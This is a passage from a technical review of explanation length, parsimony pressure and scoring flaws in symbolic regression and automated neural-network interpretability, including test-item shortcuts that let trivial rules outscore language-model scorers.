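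These labels can contain inert clauses. If no pixel is both "cat" and "car", then "cat AND NOT car" covers the same pixels as "cat" and gets the same score. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, manually set the score of such labels to 0 so that their search ignores them. In a dataset with about 1,000 concepts, a single label could have hundreds of possible inert clauses, much as one would expect from Langdon and Poli's argument.

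Labels may also grow because longer ones score better. *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco, 2021) gives the example of a unit whose label grew to ten concepts. The label listed eight kinds of sports ground, including "bullring" and "tennis court", and excluded football fields and railings. As it grew, its score rose from 0.049 to 0.169. This isn't bloat in the strict sense, because the score improved. But the search can only add concepts, and it keeps the best shorter labels as candidates, so allowing longer labels can never lower the best score.

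Makinwa and colleagues compared the overlap score with another measure, the share of images containing the labelled thing in which the unit is active on it. For the 512 units in the last layer of one network, the overlap score generally rose as labels grew from one concept to ten, while the second measure generally fell. Three-concept labels scored higher than single-concept labels on overlap for 99.8% of units, but on the second measure for only 43%.

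The fall in the second measure does not prove that the extra concepts were wrong, because this measure ignores activity outside the label. A unit that responds to every kind of sports ground could get a perfect score with the label "tennis court". When Makinwa and colleagues used this measure to choose the labels, about 86% of units received a single concept, and the scores became less closely related to the network's accuracy on the relevant images.

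*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested how length affects English explanations of 2,240 features from 28 sparse autoencoders. Zhang and Wang asked the explainer for explanations of 15, 30 or 60 words, and measured how often a scorer could use them to rank examples correctly by how strongly the feature activated.

| Words requested | Average words written | Correct rankings |
|---|---|---|
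| 15 | 23.0 | 57.3% |
| 30 | 29.3 | 58.9% |
| 60 | 35.5 | 60.2% |

Explanations that were 54% longer raised accuracy by only 2.9 percentage points. The explainer also stopped at about 35 words when it could have used 60, whereas programs in genetic programming often grow until they reach a size limit. In a separate comparison of the features that account for the largest share of activation, Zhang and Wang found that high-scoring explanations averaged 22.3 words and low-scoring ones averaged 23.9, probably because features with no simple pattern are harder to describe briefly.

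Neither result shows whether revision makes explanations needlessly long, because the explainer did not revise them in response to their scores. A test would have to record length and score on held-out text after each revision, then delete clauses one at a time to see which ones affect the score. Some added length is useful, such as the French phrasing that Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent included during revision.

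Developers often restrict the length or form of explanations in the prompt, which could hide a tendency for them to grow. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) prompts its explainer to use at most 30 words. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a filter that gives low scores to comma-separated lists mixing different meanings, even if every example matches one of the listed words.

Some scores also barely reward adding a needed clause. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) points out that the 2023 simulation score depends disproportionately on recall, the share of a feature's activity that an explanation covers. It can therefore reward the overly broad label "stop", and a search that uses this score may leave explanations too short.

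### Which theories apply to a model that rewrites text?

The protection, removal bias and crossover bias theories all depend on replacing randomly chosen branches. A language model's revisions are based on the full explanation and don't target random parts, so we have no reason to expect inert clauses to protect the useful ones, or random cuts to produce many one-word explanations.

Langdon and Poli's argument about the number of long versions does not require crossover. Their second paper, *Fitness Causes Bloat: Mutation* (1997), used mutation instead and again concluded that selection by score caused the growth. The argument could apply to English, where a sentence has many padded versions that would get the same score. However, it assumes that the search does not favor short or long candidates, which may not hold for a language model because it has its own tendencies and can be prompted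 to be brief.

Length may also depend on whether each explanation starts from an earlier one. In *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming*, Ratle and Sebag built every formula from scratch, using probabilities that they adjusted after each generation to favour the ingredients of the best formulas. Average size stayed almost constant, while in standard genetic programming it eventually grew exponentially. A pipeline that keeps the best of several separate descriptions, like Choi and colleagues', is more like this method, while an agent that keeps editing its best explanation is more like mutation in standard genetic programming. But even in the standard runs, the best formula was very small while most of the population was large, so the average candidate can grow without the final answer becoming bloated.

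An agent that accepts only higher-scoring revisions can still make its explanations longer through luck in scoring. Suppose it revises an explanation ten times, each time adding a useless clause to the best version so far, and the scores differ only by chance. The first revision has a 1 in 2 chance of getting the highest score yet, the second has a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. The expected number of useless clauses it keeps is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/11, or about two. If the agent proposed deletions as often as additions, luck would not make explanations longer on average. But an agent that looks for counterexamples has an obvious reason to add exceptions, and less reason to check whether the old ones are still needed.

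A circuit can also include inert parts, which are components the task does not need. Suppose a task needs exactly 10 of a network's 100 components and the other 90 have no effect on it. Only one circuit of 10 components works, but about 5.7 trillion circuits of 20 components contain those 10 and work equally well. If the score measures only how closely a circuit reproduces the network's output, the smallest circuit scores no higher than the larger ones, and the whole network gets a perfect score.

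Removing each component individually from the full circuit can identify many of the unnecessary ones, but it can mislead when two components do the same job. Removing either has no effect because the other takes over, so both appear unnecessary, even though the task requires one of them. Testing each removal on the circuit that remains after the earlier ones is safer.

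## Does a preference for short explanations keep false ones out?

Researchers control bloat with parsimony pressure, which favours smaller candidates. This keeps formulas small but is much less reliable at keeping false ones out. Many researchers had expected it to reduce overfitting too, because of Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well.

### Ways to keep formulas small

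The simplest method is a hard limit on size or depth. Programs usually enforce it by discarding an oversized offspring and keeping one of its parents instead. According to Poli and colleagues, this fills the population with formulas that nearly break the limit, because those formulas have the most oversized offspring and so are copied unchanged most often. Depth limits lead to bushy trees with most branches at full depth, while size limits lead to long, stringy ones. Giving oversized offspring a score of 0 avoids this problem. The limit must also be large enough to allow a correct formula. Poli and colleagues suggest estimating the size of the smallest possible solution and adding 50% to 200%, which gives a limit of 11 to 21 nodes for the seven-node formula x · x + x + 1.

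Another method subtracts c × size from each formula's score, where c is a constant and higher scores are better. The formulas still bloat if c is too small, but if it is too large, the original score barely affects the search, which settles on tiny, useless formulas. A good value of c depends on the problem and can change during a run.

The size evolution equation gives a value of c that holds the average size steady. When a program selects formulas in proportion to their scores, the expected change in average size is

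Cov(size, score) / average score

Subtracting c × size from the scores changes the covariance to Cov(size, score) − c × Var(size). This is zero, and growth stops, when

c = Cov(size, score) / Var(size)

In the earlier example, half the formulas had size 5 and a score of 4, and the other half had size 15 and a score of 6. Every size is 5 away from the average of 10, and every score is 1 away from the average of 5 in the same direction. The covariance is therefore 5 and the variance of size is 25, so c is 5 / 25 = 0.2. The adjusted scores are 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 3 for the small formulas and 6 − 0.2 × 15 = 3 for the large ones. Selection now picks both sizes equally often, and the expected average size stays at 10 instead of rising to 11.

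But the large formulas really did score better, and this value of c removes their advantage in the search, so it stops useful growth as well as bloat. A variant lets the user choose how the average size should change over the run. Kronberger, Kommenda and Affenzeller (2011) automated this choice in *Overfitting detection and adaptive covariant parsimony pressure for symbolic regression*. Their program detects overfitting from the correlation between the formulas' scores on training data and on separate validation data. It shrinks the formulas when they overfit and otherwise lets them grow. This reduced overfitting on both real datasets they tried.

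The Tarpeian method gives a score of 0 to some longer-than-average formulas, chosen at random. In the same example, giving a third of the large formulas a 0 would also hold the average size at 10, because the remaining two thirds, scoring 6 each, would have the same total score as all the small formulas. The method also saves time because the program never runs the formulas it rejects.

Lexicographic selection uses size only to break ties in score. It never penalizes a better-scoring formula for its size, but it also doesn't penalize a branch that improves the score slightly by fitting noise.

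A program can also keep accuracy and size separate and return the most accurate formula of each size, a set called the Pareto front. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, objects that the front does not show how much extra accuracy justifies an extra node. Users have to choose a formula by eye or by rule of thumb, and different rules can give very different answers.

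### Weighing length against errors

Description length measures both the size and the accuracy of a hypothesis in bits. It is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis plus the number needed to state its errors. Suppose label A for a feature takes 20 bits to state and is wrong about 1.2% of tokens, while the more detailed label B takes 45 bits and is wrong about 0.9%. Given the text, a label and a list of the places where the label is wrong, a reader can work out exactly where the feature is active. Listing the positions of k errors among n tokens takes log₂ C(n, k) bits, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

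| Tokens | Label | Errors | Bits for the label | Bits for the errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | A | 12 | 20 | 91 | 111 |
| 1,000 | B | 9 | 45 | 71 | 116 |
| 5,000 | A | 60 | 20 | 465 | 485 |
| 5,000 | B | 45 | 45 | 366 | 411 |

Counting the bits for both the label and its errors, label A gives the shorter total on 1,000 tokens and label B does on 5,000. B's extra detail adds 25 bits however much text there is, while the saving from fewer errors grows with the text. The two totals are equal at about 1,300 tokens. Each error adds about 6.5 bits here, so 25 bits of extra wording shorten the total if they remove at least four errors.

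Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira developed a version for formulas. It measures information in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits:

L = −ln(likelihood) + k ln(u) + Σ ln(cⱼ) + Σ [½ ln(Iᵢ) + ln|θᵢ|] − (p/2) ln(3)

The likelihood is the probability of the data according to the formula, so −ln(likelihood) is the description length of the errors. The structure adds k ln(u), where k is the number of nodes and u is the number of different symbols. Each whole number cⱼ in the formula adds ln(cⱼ). The remaining terms are the description length of the p fitted constants θᵢ. Iᵢ measures how sharply the fit worsens when θᵢ changes, so a constant with a larger Iᵢ needs more decimal places and a longer description.

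The structure of x · x + x + 1, with seven nodes and four symbols, takes 7 × ln(4), or 9.7 nats, to describe. The 17-node version from the previous section uses six symbols, so its structure takes 17 × ln(6), or 30.5 nats. Both make the same errors, so a preference for short explanations clearly favors the seven-node version.

Bayesian model selection gives a similar result in a different way. It ranks formulas by how probable they make the data, averaged over all plausible values of their constants, whereas ordinary fitting considers only the best values. Suppose a constant could be anywhere from −10 to 10, but the data fit well only within a range 0.2 wide. The average probability is then about a hundredth of the highest, so adding the constant improves the formula's rank only if its best value makes the data more than about a hundred times as probable. If the constant could be anywhere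 from −100 to 100, the factor would be about a thousand, so the result depends on a range that the user may have chosen arbitrarily. *A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression* (Soltani, Kronberger and colleagues, 2026) mentions fractional Bayes factors as a remedy. These use a fraction of the information in the data to narrow the range before comparing formulas. Bomarito and colleagues introduced Bayesian selection to genetic programming in 2022 to reduce bloat and overfitting.

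Desmond shows that description length is approximately a Bayesian score that starts by assuming that simple structures are more probable. If that assumption is right, a formula whose description length is 7 nats lower than another's is about e⁷, or 1,100, times as probable.

### Does the true formula win?

Soltani and colleagues tested several criteria on seven known formulas. For each formula, they generated 100 noisy data points, then replaced random parts of the formula with random branches until they had 100 altered versions that fit the data better than the original. They checked how high each criterion ranked the true formula.

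| Criterion | What it penalises | Average rank of the true formula | Best rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training error | Nothing | 61.7 | 21 |
| Akaike information criterion | Number of constants | 8.9 | 4 |
| Bayesian information criterion | Number of constants, more heavily | 6.0 | 2 |
| Description length | Nodes, symbols and constants | 5.1 | 2 |

Penalising complexity helped a great deal, but no criterion ranked the true formula first for any of the seven. The test probably favoured criteria that penalise complexity, because grafting random branches onto a formula tends to lengthen it, so most false candidates would have been longer than the true formula. In practice, a search also finds false formulas that are shorter than the true one.

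Results on real data are less encouraging. In *Comparative Analysis of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression Using Genetic Programming*, Ramlan, Kronberger and colleagues (2026) compared criteria on 20 real datasets and found none that reliably identified the formulas with the lowest error on new data. Criteria that mainly reward accuracy often led to overfitting, while those that reward simplicity could select formulas too simple to fit the data. Soltani and colleagues suggest that the criteria may rest on wrong assumptions about the noise in those datasets, or that the difference comes from how the candidate formulas were produced.

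When data are scarce, choosing by description length can favour a false formula because it is short. Desmond's program scores every possible formula up to about ten nodes. On 32 measurements of how fast the universe was expanding at different times, it ranked 38 formulas above the standard equation from cosmology. The best had five nodes, compared with seven in the standard equation, and scored 7.12 nats better, which would make it 1,240 times as probable. The two formulas give almost the same values over the range of the data, so the shorter one ranks higher because of its length. Desmond does not conclude that the standard equation is wrong.

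A test on simulated data, where the true formula was known, supports this caution. Desmond also looked for a formula relating the acceleration of matter in galaxies to the gravity of their visible stars and gas. According to one theory, when this gravity is very weak, the acceleration should be proportional to its square root. In most of the best formulas, the acceleration instead levelled off at a constant. But the same thing happened with data simulated from a formula that does follow the square root. These data had the same limited range and large uncertainties as the real data, and false formulas outranked the true one.

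### Small formulas can still overfit

Vanneschi and colleagues tested their separate measures of bloat and overfitting on a two-dimensional test function and two real problems with many variables. They also measured functional complexity, or how irregularly a formula's output behaves. A related study, *Operator equalisation, bloat and overfitting* (2009), used formulas to predict how much of a swallowed drug reaches the bloodstream. It sorted the formulas into size classes and controlled how many each class could hold. This eliminated bloat and produced smaller formulas that predicted new data no worse than those from standard genetic programming. However, Magessi's *Controlling Functional Complexity for Overfitting Avoidance in Genetic Programming* (2024) cites this study among several in which the formulas still overfitted without bloat.

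Magessi's review covers similar results for other kinds of parsimony pressure. On six classification datasets, lexicographic selection made the final programs much smaller without improving their accuracy on new data. The Tarpeian method improved accuracy on some symbolic regression problems and reduced it on others, particularly when it rejected a large share of the long formulas. *Soft target and functional complexity reduction* found no correlation between a formula's size and its accuracy on new data.

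Other experiments have found a benefit, including those with Kronberger and colleagues' method. *Continuous Pruning for Symbolic Regression* (Werth and Affenzeller, 2025) reports less overfitting when formulas are simplified throughout the run. This simplification also changed the course of the search, so the improvement may not be due to smaller formulas alone.

The results are mixed partly because a formula's size is a poor guide to how it behaves. Sambo, Azad and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Simple and Accurate Symbolic Regression Models via Asynchronous Parallel Computing*, give the example of 9x + 6x + 3x + 2x + x, which has 17 nodes but simplifies to the straight line 21x. By comparison, sin(x) has two nodes and oscillates indefinitely. The formulas sin(2x) and sin(9x) are the same size, but sin(9x) oscillates much faster and can follow noise more closely.

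Sambo and colleagues instead measured complexity by computing time. Their program evaluates many formulas at once and adds each one to the breeding population as soon as it finishes, so quicker formulas can start breeding earlier. On all six test problems, the results were more accurate than those of standard genetic programming, with or without size control. Size control produced simpler formulas, but they were less accurate on test data.

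Other researchers measure how sharply a formula's output bends. Magessi's measure sorts the data points by each input variable in turn, calculates the slope between each pair of neighbours, and adds up the changes from one slope to the next. The straight line 21x has a complexity of 0, however many nodes its formula has. Across eight datasets, the rank correlation between this measure and overfitting (test error minus training error) ranged from 0.72 to 0.92.

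These correlations may exaggerate the connection. Magessi calculated them from the best formula in every generation, and complexity and overfitting can both increase as a run continues, which would correlate them even if neither affected the other. Runs that selected for low complexity as well as low error provide stronger evidence. They generally overfitted less than standard runs, although their formulas were often about as large, and on some datasets larger.

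Earlier studies of such measures had mixed results. *An empirical study of functional complexity as an indicator of overfitting* (2011) tested one measure based on slope and another based on how jagged the output is, and found both to be poor indicators of overfitting in general. *A Quantitative Study of Learning and Generalization in Genetic Programming* (Castelli, Manzoni and colleagues, 2011) had more success on three real problems with a measure that counts how often nearby inputs give very different outputs. Selecting for smoothness alone may also not be enough. *Soft target and functional complexity reduction* eliminated overfitting on all its test problems only by combining a smoothness measure with a score that takes account of outputs from earlier in the run.

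### One-sentence labels

The symbolic regression studies measured formulas, so their results apply to English labels only by analogy. Longer explanations did slightly better in Zhang and Wang's comparison, so it is no evidence that shorter labels are more accurate.

A preference for short explanations can favour a false label over a true one when exceptions are rare. Suppose a feature is active on legal text, except for one kind of clause that accounts for one token in 100,000. A sample of 1,600 tokens, about the number in Choi and colleagues' scoring, has less than a 2% chance of containing such a token. Without one, "legal text" and "legal text, except for this kind of clause" get the same score, and a rule that breaks ties by length will pick the shorter, false label. If stating the exception takes 25 bits and each error adds 6.5, minimising description length will also leave out the exception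 until it has occurred four times, which would take about 400,000 tokens on average.

Researchers can usually collect that much text, and then description length no longer favours short labels. On 10 million tokens, label B would save about 197,000 bits over label A, while being only 25 bits longer. Tokens from the same passage are not independent, but even if this cut the saving by a factor of 14, as in the earlier example of clustering, about 14,000 bits would remain. Description length would therefore justify explanations far longer than the 30 words that *Beyond Token Scale* allows. With this much data, the main reason to limit a label to one sentence is that people have to read it. A pipeline could store the exceptions separately for anyone who needs them.

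### Sparse features and small circuits

Parsimony pressure also affects which features researchers find in the first place. Many sparse autoencoders learn by minimising

reconstruction error + λ × sum of the feature activations

This penalty has a constant coefficient, like c × size, and λ has to be set with similar care. If the reconstruction error is the squared difference and λ is 0.2, a single feature with a true strength of 1 gets an activation of 0.9, and one with a true strength below 0.1 gets an activation of zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* uses a hard limit instead, keeping only the k largest activations for each token. This avoids shrinking the activations, but it leaves out some features when more than k are present.

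The penalty can also create exceptions that are not in the network. Suppose a network represents "animal" and "snake" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are present whenever the text mentions a snake. An autoencoder with a feature for each direction needs two activations of 1 on the word "snake", which sum to 2. If its snake feature instead points halfway between the two directions, a single activation of 1.41 gives the same reconstruction, and the animal feature can stay off for snakes. This lowers the penalty with no loss of accuracy, so training favours it.

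Interpretability researchers call this feature absorption. The animal feature is now active on every animal except snakes, but an explainer given only passages about dogs, horses and birds will label it "animals". This short label omits the exception, which the autoencoder's penalty created. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that the network does not treat snakes as animals.

Small circuits can leave out exceptions in much the same way. Suppose a researcher removes every component whose absence changes the output by less than 2% on average. A component that is essential for one prompt in 100 and does nothing for the others has an average effect of about 1%, so the researcher will remove it. The smaller circuit closely reproduces the network's average behaviour but fails on the prompts that needed the missing component. Checking the largest error on any prompt, as well as the average,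 would reveal these failures.

### Short in which language?

The size of an explanation also depends on the language used to write it. In Desmond's example, if tan is one of the available operators, tan(x) has two nodes and two symbols, and its structure takes 2 × ln(2), or 1.4 nats, to encode. Without tan, the program has to write sin(x)/cos(x), which has five nodes and four symbols and takes 5 × ln(4), or 6.9 nats. The two expressions make identical predictions, but the difference of 5.5 nats makes the first 256 times as probable before any data are considered.

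A formula can also be short without being plausible. Desmond looked for a formula for the energy thought to have driven the universe's expansion just after the Big Bang, with only three measurements to test it against. The top-ranked formula was exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))), which has only six nodes but is unlikely to come from any sensible physical theory. Instead of counting nodes and symbols, Desmond and colleagues use a model trained on known equations to estimate how often operators appear together. Physicists often add sine waves together but rarely take the sine of a sine, so this model can give sin(x) + sin(y) a higher probability than sin(sin(x + y)).

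A preference for short English labels favours concepts that people already have words for, whether or not the network uses them. A feature for sarcasm has a one-word label, though no short computer program could detect sarcasm reliably. A feature active on words with "e" as their third letter takes a phrase to describe in English, but only three characters, "..e", as a search pattern.

A circuit's size depends on what counts as one component. In GPT-2 small, each layer has 12 attention heads, which move information between tokens. A circuit of two whole attention layers has two components if each layer counts as one, but 24 if each head does. A circuit of five heads spread over five layers has five components either way, so it is larger than the first circuit when layers are counted and much smaller when heads are.

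## Can an explanation score well without saying anything about the network?

A search can favour good explanations only if its score depends on their content. The score published in one of the best-known symbolic regression papers does not, and several scores used in automated interpretability have a milder form of this problem.

### A score that is the same for every formula

In *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, Schmidt and Lipson (2009) looked for formulas that summarise how a physical system moves, especially conservation laws, in which some quantity stays constant. They used motion tracking to record masses on springs, a pendulum, and a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from another. Many useless formulas are also constant, such as sin²(x) + cos²(x), which equals 1 for any x. To exclude these, Schmidt and Lipson required each formula to predict how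 much one variable changes when another does.

For each system, the program produced about ten formulas of different sizes, and the researchers picked the final one by hand. The results included correct formulas for energy, which they said the program had found "without any prior knowledge about physics, kinematics, or geometry".

The score for systems with more than two variables appears in the *Supporting Online Material for Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (2009). It treats two of the variables, x and y, as dependent on each other, and calculates two quantities for a candidate formula f:

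δf/δy = ∂f/∂y + (∂f/∂x) × (dx/dy)

δf/δx = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂y) × (dy/dx)

Here ∂f/∂x is the rate at which f changes when only x changes, and dx/dy is the change in x per unit change in y, measured from the data. The formula's prediction for dx/dy is ∂f/∂y divided by ∂f/∂x. The score is the average of −log(1 + |measured dx/dy − predicted dx/dy|) over all the data points, for the pair of variables where that average is lowest. A formula with no prediction errors gets the highest possible score, 0.

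Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*, proved that every formula gets a score of 0. Multiplying δf/δx by dx/dy gives

(∂f/∂x) × (dx/dy) + ∂f/∂y

which is the same as δf/δy. The predicted ratio is therefore always the measured dx/dy, whatever f is.

Suppose that x = 1, y = 4 and dx/dy = 2 at some moment. For the formula x² + 3y, δf/δy is 3 + 2 × 2 = 7 and δf/δx is 2 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5, so the prediction is 7 / 3.5 = 2. For the unrelated formula xy, the prediction is 9 / 4.5, which is also 2. Any other formula gives the same prediction unless the calculation divides by zero.

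The supplement includes a worked example for the energy of the double pendulum. Schmidt and Lipson simplified the predicted ratio and found that it equalled the measured one. They took this to confirm that the score works, but any other formula would have passed the same check.

### How the program may have found real laws

A score that is the same for every formula cannot guide a search, so the program probably used a different one. The supplement mentions variations that change the sign of the measured ratio or take absolute values, but taken literally, these also give every formula the same score. Reversing the sign makes the error 2 × |dx/dy|, and taking absolute values makes it 0.

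Hillar and Sommer suggest that the program used the ordinary rates ∂f/∂x and ∂f/∂y, without the extra terms. If one variable is a position x and the other is its velocity v, a formula then scores well when

a × ∂f/∂v + v × ∂f/∂x = 0

where a is the acceleration. For a mass on a spring with a = −6x, the energy is ½v² + 3x² (taking the mass as 1). The left side is then −6xv + 6xv, which is 0 as required. For the false formula v² + x², it is −12xv + 2xv, or −10xv, so this score can tell the two apart.

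This condition builds in some mechanics. In a system with several moving parts, f is constant if the expression on the left sums to 0 over all the parts. The suggested score is based on a stricter condition, that the expression is 0 for a single part. Energy meets this condition in simple systems because of Hamilton's equations, a standard formulation of mechanics. If the plus sign is changed to a minus, the condition can instead amount to Newton's second law. Hillar and Sommer therefore concluded that the claim of no prior knowledge appears to be false.

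The condition also has many solutions, including the energy and its square. Hillar and Sommer think the program may have returned the energy rather than its square because the size of formulas was limited. Schmidt and Lipson acknowledged that the choice of data also biases the program, with velocities favouring energy laws and the addition of accelerations favouring equations of motion.

None of this makes the energy formulas wrong. Building physics into a score is a reasonable way to look for physical laws, and Hillar and Sommer propose two scores that do this explicitly. But a perfect value on the published score isn't evidence for any formula, and the results don't show that a program can discover mechanics from data alone.

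*Science*, which had published the original paper, rejected Hillar and Sommer's comment. They had posted a version online in 2009 as *On the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*. Its entry in a genetic programming bibliography also cites a rebuttal by Schmidt from the same year.

### Scores that barely react to a wrong label

Some common interpretability scores hardly change when an explanation becomes much worse, though none is the same for every explanation. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical neuron that is active on pets and is tested on six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of the neuron's active images that fit the label. Precision is the share of images fitting the label on which the neuron is active.

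| Label | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet", so it cannot detect a label that is too broad, while precision cannot detect one that is too narrow. Only intersection over union ranks the correct label above all the others.

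Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests of scoring methods. Both start from the correct label for a neuron, stored as a list of the inputs that fit it. The missing labels test removes about half of those inputs at random, which makes the label too narrow. The extra labels test adds random inputs until the list is about twice as long, which makes the label too broad. A scoring method passes if its score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons in both tests. They ran the tests on real units from image and language models and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly.

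The table gives the share of real units for which each score fell.

| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels | Overall result, including simulated neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | Fails |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fails |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | Fails |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fails |
| Correlation, inputs sampled evenly | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |
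| F1 score | 93.7% | 99.8% | Passes |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |

The F1 score combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are. Of the 18 scores tested, the only others to pass were cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Two were borderline, and the rest, including plain accuracy and rank correlation, failed.

Balanced accuracy, the usual measure for detection and fuzzing, is a poor measure when features are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active on one input in 1,000, and a label fits all of those inputs plus an equal number of others. Half the inputs the label fits don't activate the feature, so its F1 score is only 0.67. But the label is wrong about only one in 999 inactive inputs, so its balanced accuracy is 0.9995. A real label that is too broad may score lower than this if the test deliberately includes inputs similar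 to the active ones, such as "bus stop" for the feature on "stop".

Top-and-random sampling causes a similar problem for correlation. This method, used for the 2023 simulation score, takes some inputs from those that most activate the neuron and the rest at random. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 of each. With the label just described, there is only a 2.5% chance that the 25 random inputs include one that the label wrongly covers. If they don't, the label looks perfect. Oikarinen and colleagues say this explains why Huang and colleagues (2023) found that some of GPT-4's neuron explanations had very high simulation scores but relatively low F1 scores.

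Tests that generate new inputs from a label have the opposite weakness. If a researcher generates pictures of dogs to test the label "dog", the pet neuron will be active on all of them, and the test will not show that the neuron is also active on cats.

Oikarinen and colleagues present their tests as a minimum requirement. A score that passes them can still mislead if the test items reveal the answer.

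### Test items that give away the answer

Chen looked for such giveaways by testing rules that ignore both the explanation and the text. The main data came from Neuronpedia, a website that stores features, explanations and test results. Chen took 500 random features of GPT-2 small with 1,001 stored fuzzing runs, almost all scored by Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B. In a fuzzing run, the scorer judges whether marked tokens fit the explanation. The centre rule, which answers yes whenever the ninth of the 17 tokens is marked, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models, which were given the explanations, averaged 0.838.

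The rule works because of how the software prepares the passages. Cropping puts the strongest activation on the ninth token in 91.3% of active passages. The software then marks every token with at least 30% of the passage's highest activation, so it nearly always marks the ninth. Inactive passages have no activations to mark, so the software picks positions at random. But it restarts its random number generator from the same value each time, so it keeps picking the same positions, which almost never include the ninth.

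The number of marks also distinguishes active passages from inactive ones. In each inactive passage, the software marks as many tokens as are active in the average active passage, rounded up. That average includes weakly active tokens, which the software doesn't mark in the active passages themselves. Inactive passages therefore have 3.6 marks on average, while active ones have only 1.9. A rule that only counts marks scored 0.969.

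Chen had to reconstruct the marks, because Neuronpedia stores the passages and the scorers' answers but not which tokens were marked. The reconstruction relies on the software's current code and an inferred version number. If the version is wrong, only the positions of the marks in inactive passages would change. If those positions were random, the centre token would be marked in about a fifth of the inactive passages, and the centre rule's expected score would be 0.880. It would beat the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could easily be chance. The counting rule doesn't depend on positions, so its score would still be 0.969.

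Other software has different giveaways:

- Newer Neuronpedia runs for the model Gemma 2 2B use 127-token passages with the strongest activation anywhere. The centre rule scored only 0.552, but the counting rule scored 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models. This result covers just 27 runs on 12 features.
- The current version of EleutherAI's open-source pipeline no longer centres passages by default. However, it marks the same position in every inactive passage, and in only 4.3% of active ones. Answering yes when that position has no mark scored 0.978.
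- SAEBench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, does centre its passages but has no marks, so rules based on marks don't apply.

Chen also found that the EleutherAI pipeline had already shown the explainer 10 of the 50 test passages for each feature, so those 10 were not held-out data.

Simulation tests can have the same flaw. Suppose a test has 20 active passages of 17 tokens, each with an activation of 1 on the centre token and 0 elsewhere, and five inactive passages. Predicting 1 for the centre token of all 25 passages and 0 for every other token gives a correlation of 0.89 without using an explanation. On the 500 features, where activations vary in strength and spread to other tokens, this rule gave an average correlation of 0.732.

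Chen found another shortcut in OpenAI's 2023 data, in a sample of 400 GPT-2 XL neurons. The published files list the five passages that most activate each neuron first. A rule that predicts activity on every token of those five passages, and none elsewhere, had an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4 using its explanations. The rule did better on 287 of the 400 neurons. Chen thought of the rule only after examining the data, and GPT-4 could not have used it because it didn't see the passages in this order.

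The result still shows how little a correlation of 0.160 proves about individual tokens. The correlation has two parts:

r = r_w × √(1 − η²) × √(1 − η̂²) + r_b × η × η̂

The first part measures how well the predictions pick out the active tokens within a passage, and the second measures how well they show which passages are more active overall. r_w is the correlation within passages, and r_b is the correlation between passage averages. η² is the share of the variation in real activations that comes from differences between passages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. A rule that gives every token in a passage the same value has η̂ = 1, so the first part is zero and the rule's score is at most η. For these neurons η averaged 0.288, so a scorer given only each passage's average activation could beat GPT-4 without identifying any active tokens.

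This also affects comparisons between scorers. Chen tested Jev, a commercial model that chooses among listed answers instead of writing text, on the same neurons and explanations. Jev's average score was 0.197, which was 0.037 higher than GPT-4's, but about 0.027 of that difference came from telling passages apart.

### Did the scorers use the shortcut?

Chen tested whether language models use the centre rule, a shortcut in the test items, by looking for fuzzing items where the rule gives the wrong answer. The first 50 features had 16 such items for each of three language models. A model that followed the rule would get all 16 wrong. The three models got 14, 14 and 15 right, so they rarely followed it, although 16 items are too few to rule out some influence.

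It is less clear whether the models used the number of marks. They tended to do better on features where the counting rule also did better, with rank correlations of about 0.3, but those features may have been easier to recognise for other reasons.

Chen also tested whether the centring of passages changes which features score highest. For 49 features, Jev scored explanations on both the stored passages and new ones without the shortcut. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.73, so the order of the features was fairly similar. The stored scores also correlated with the centre rule's scores, at 0.51. By criteria Chen had set in advance, these results did not show that the shortcut reorders features. But the test might miss a moderate effect, because on artificial data it detected reordering only when the shortcut's weight in the scores reached 60%.

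The choice between explanations of the same feature is just as uncertain. The explanation that scored best on the stored passages also scored best on the new ones for 36 of the 49 features. But the best explanation differed between two halves of the same set about as often as it did between the two sets, so the test had too few passages to show whether switching to new passages changes which explanation is best.

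A scorer trained on such items is more likely to learn the shortcut. Chen trained a small language model to predict which tokens activate a feature, using the stored passages and explanations for 360 features. On 100 other features, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.526 with the real activations. A second copy, trained without explanations, reached 0.438, or 83% of that. On passages without the shortcut, the first model's average fell to 0.193. Those passages also differed in length and in the share that were active, so the shortcut may not account for the whole drop.

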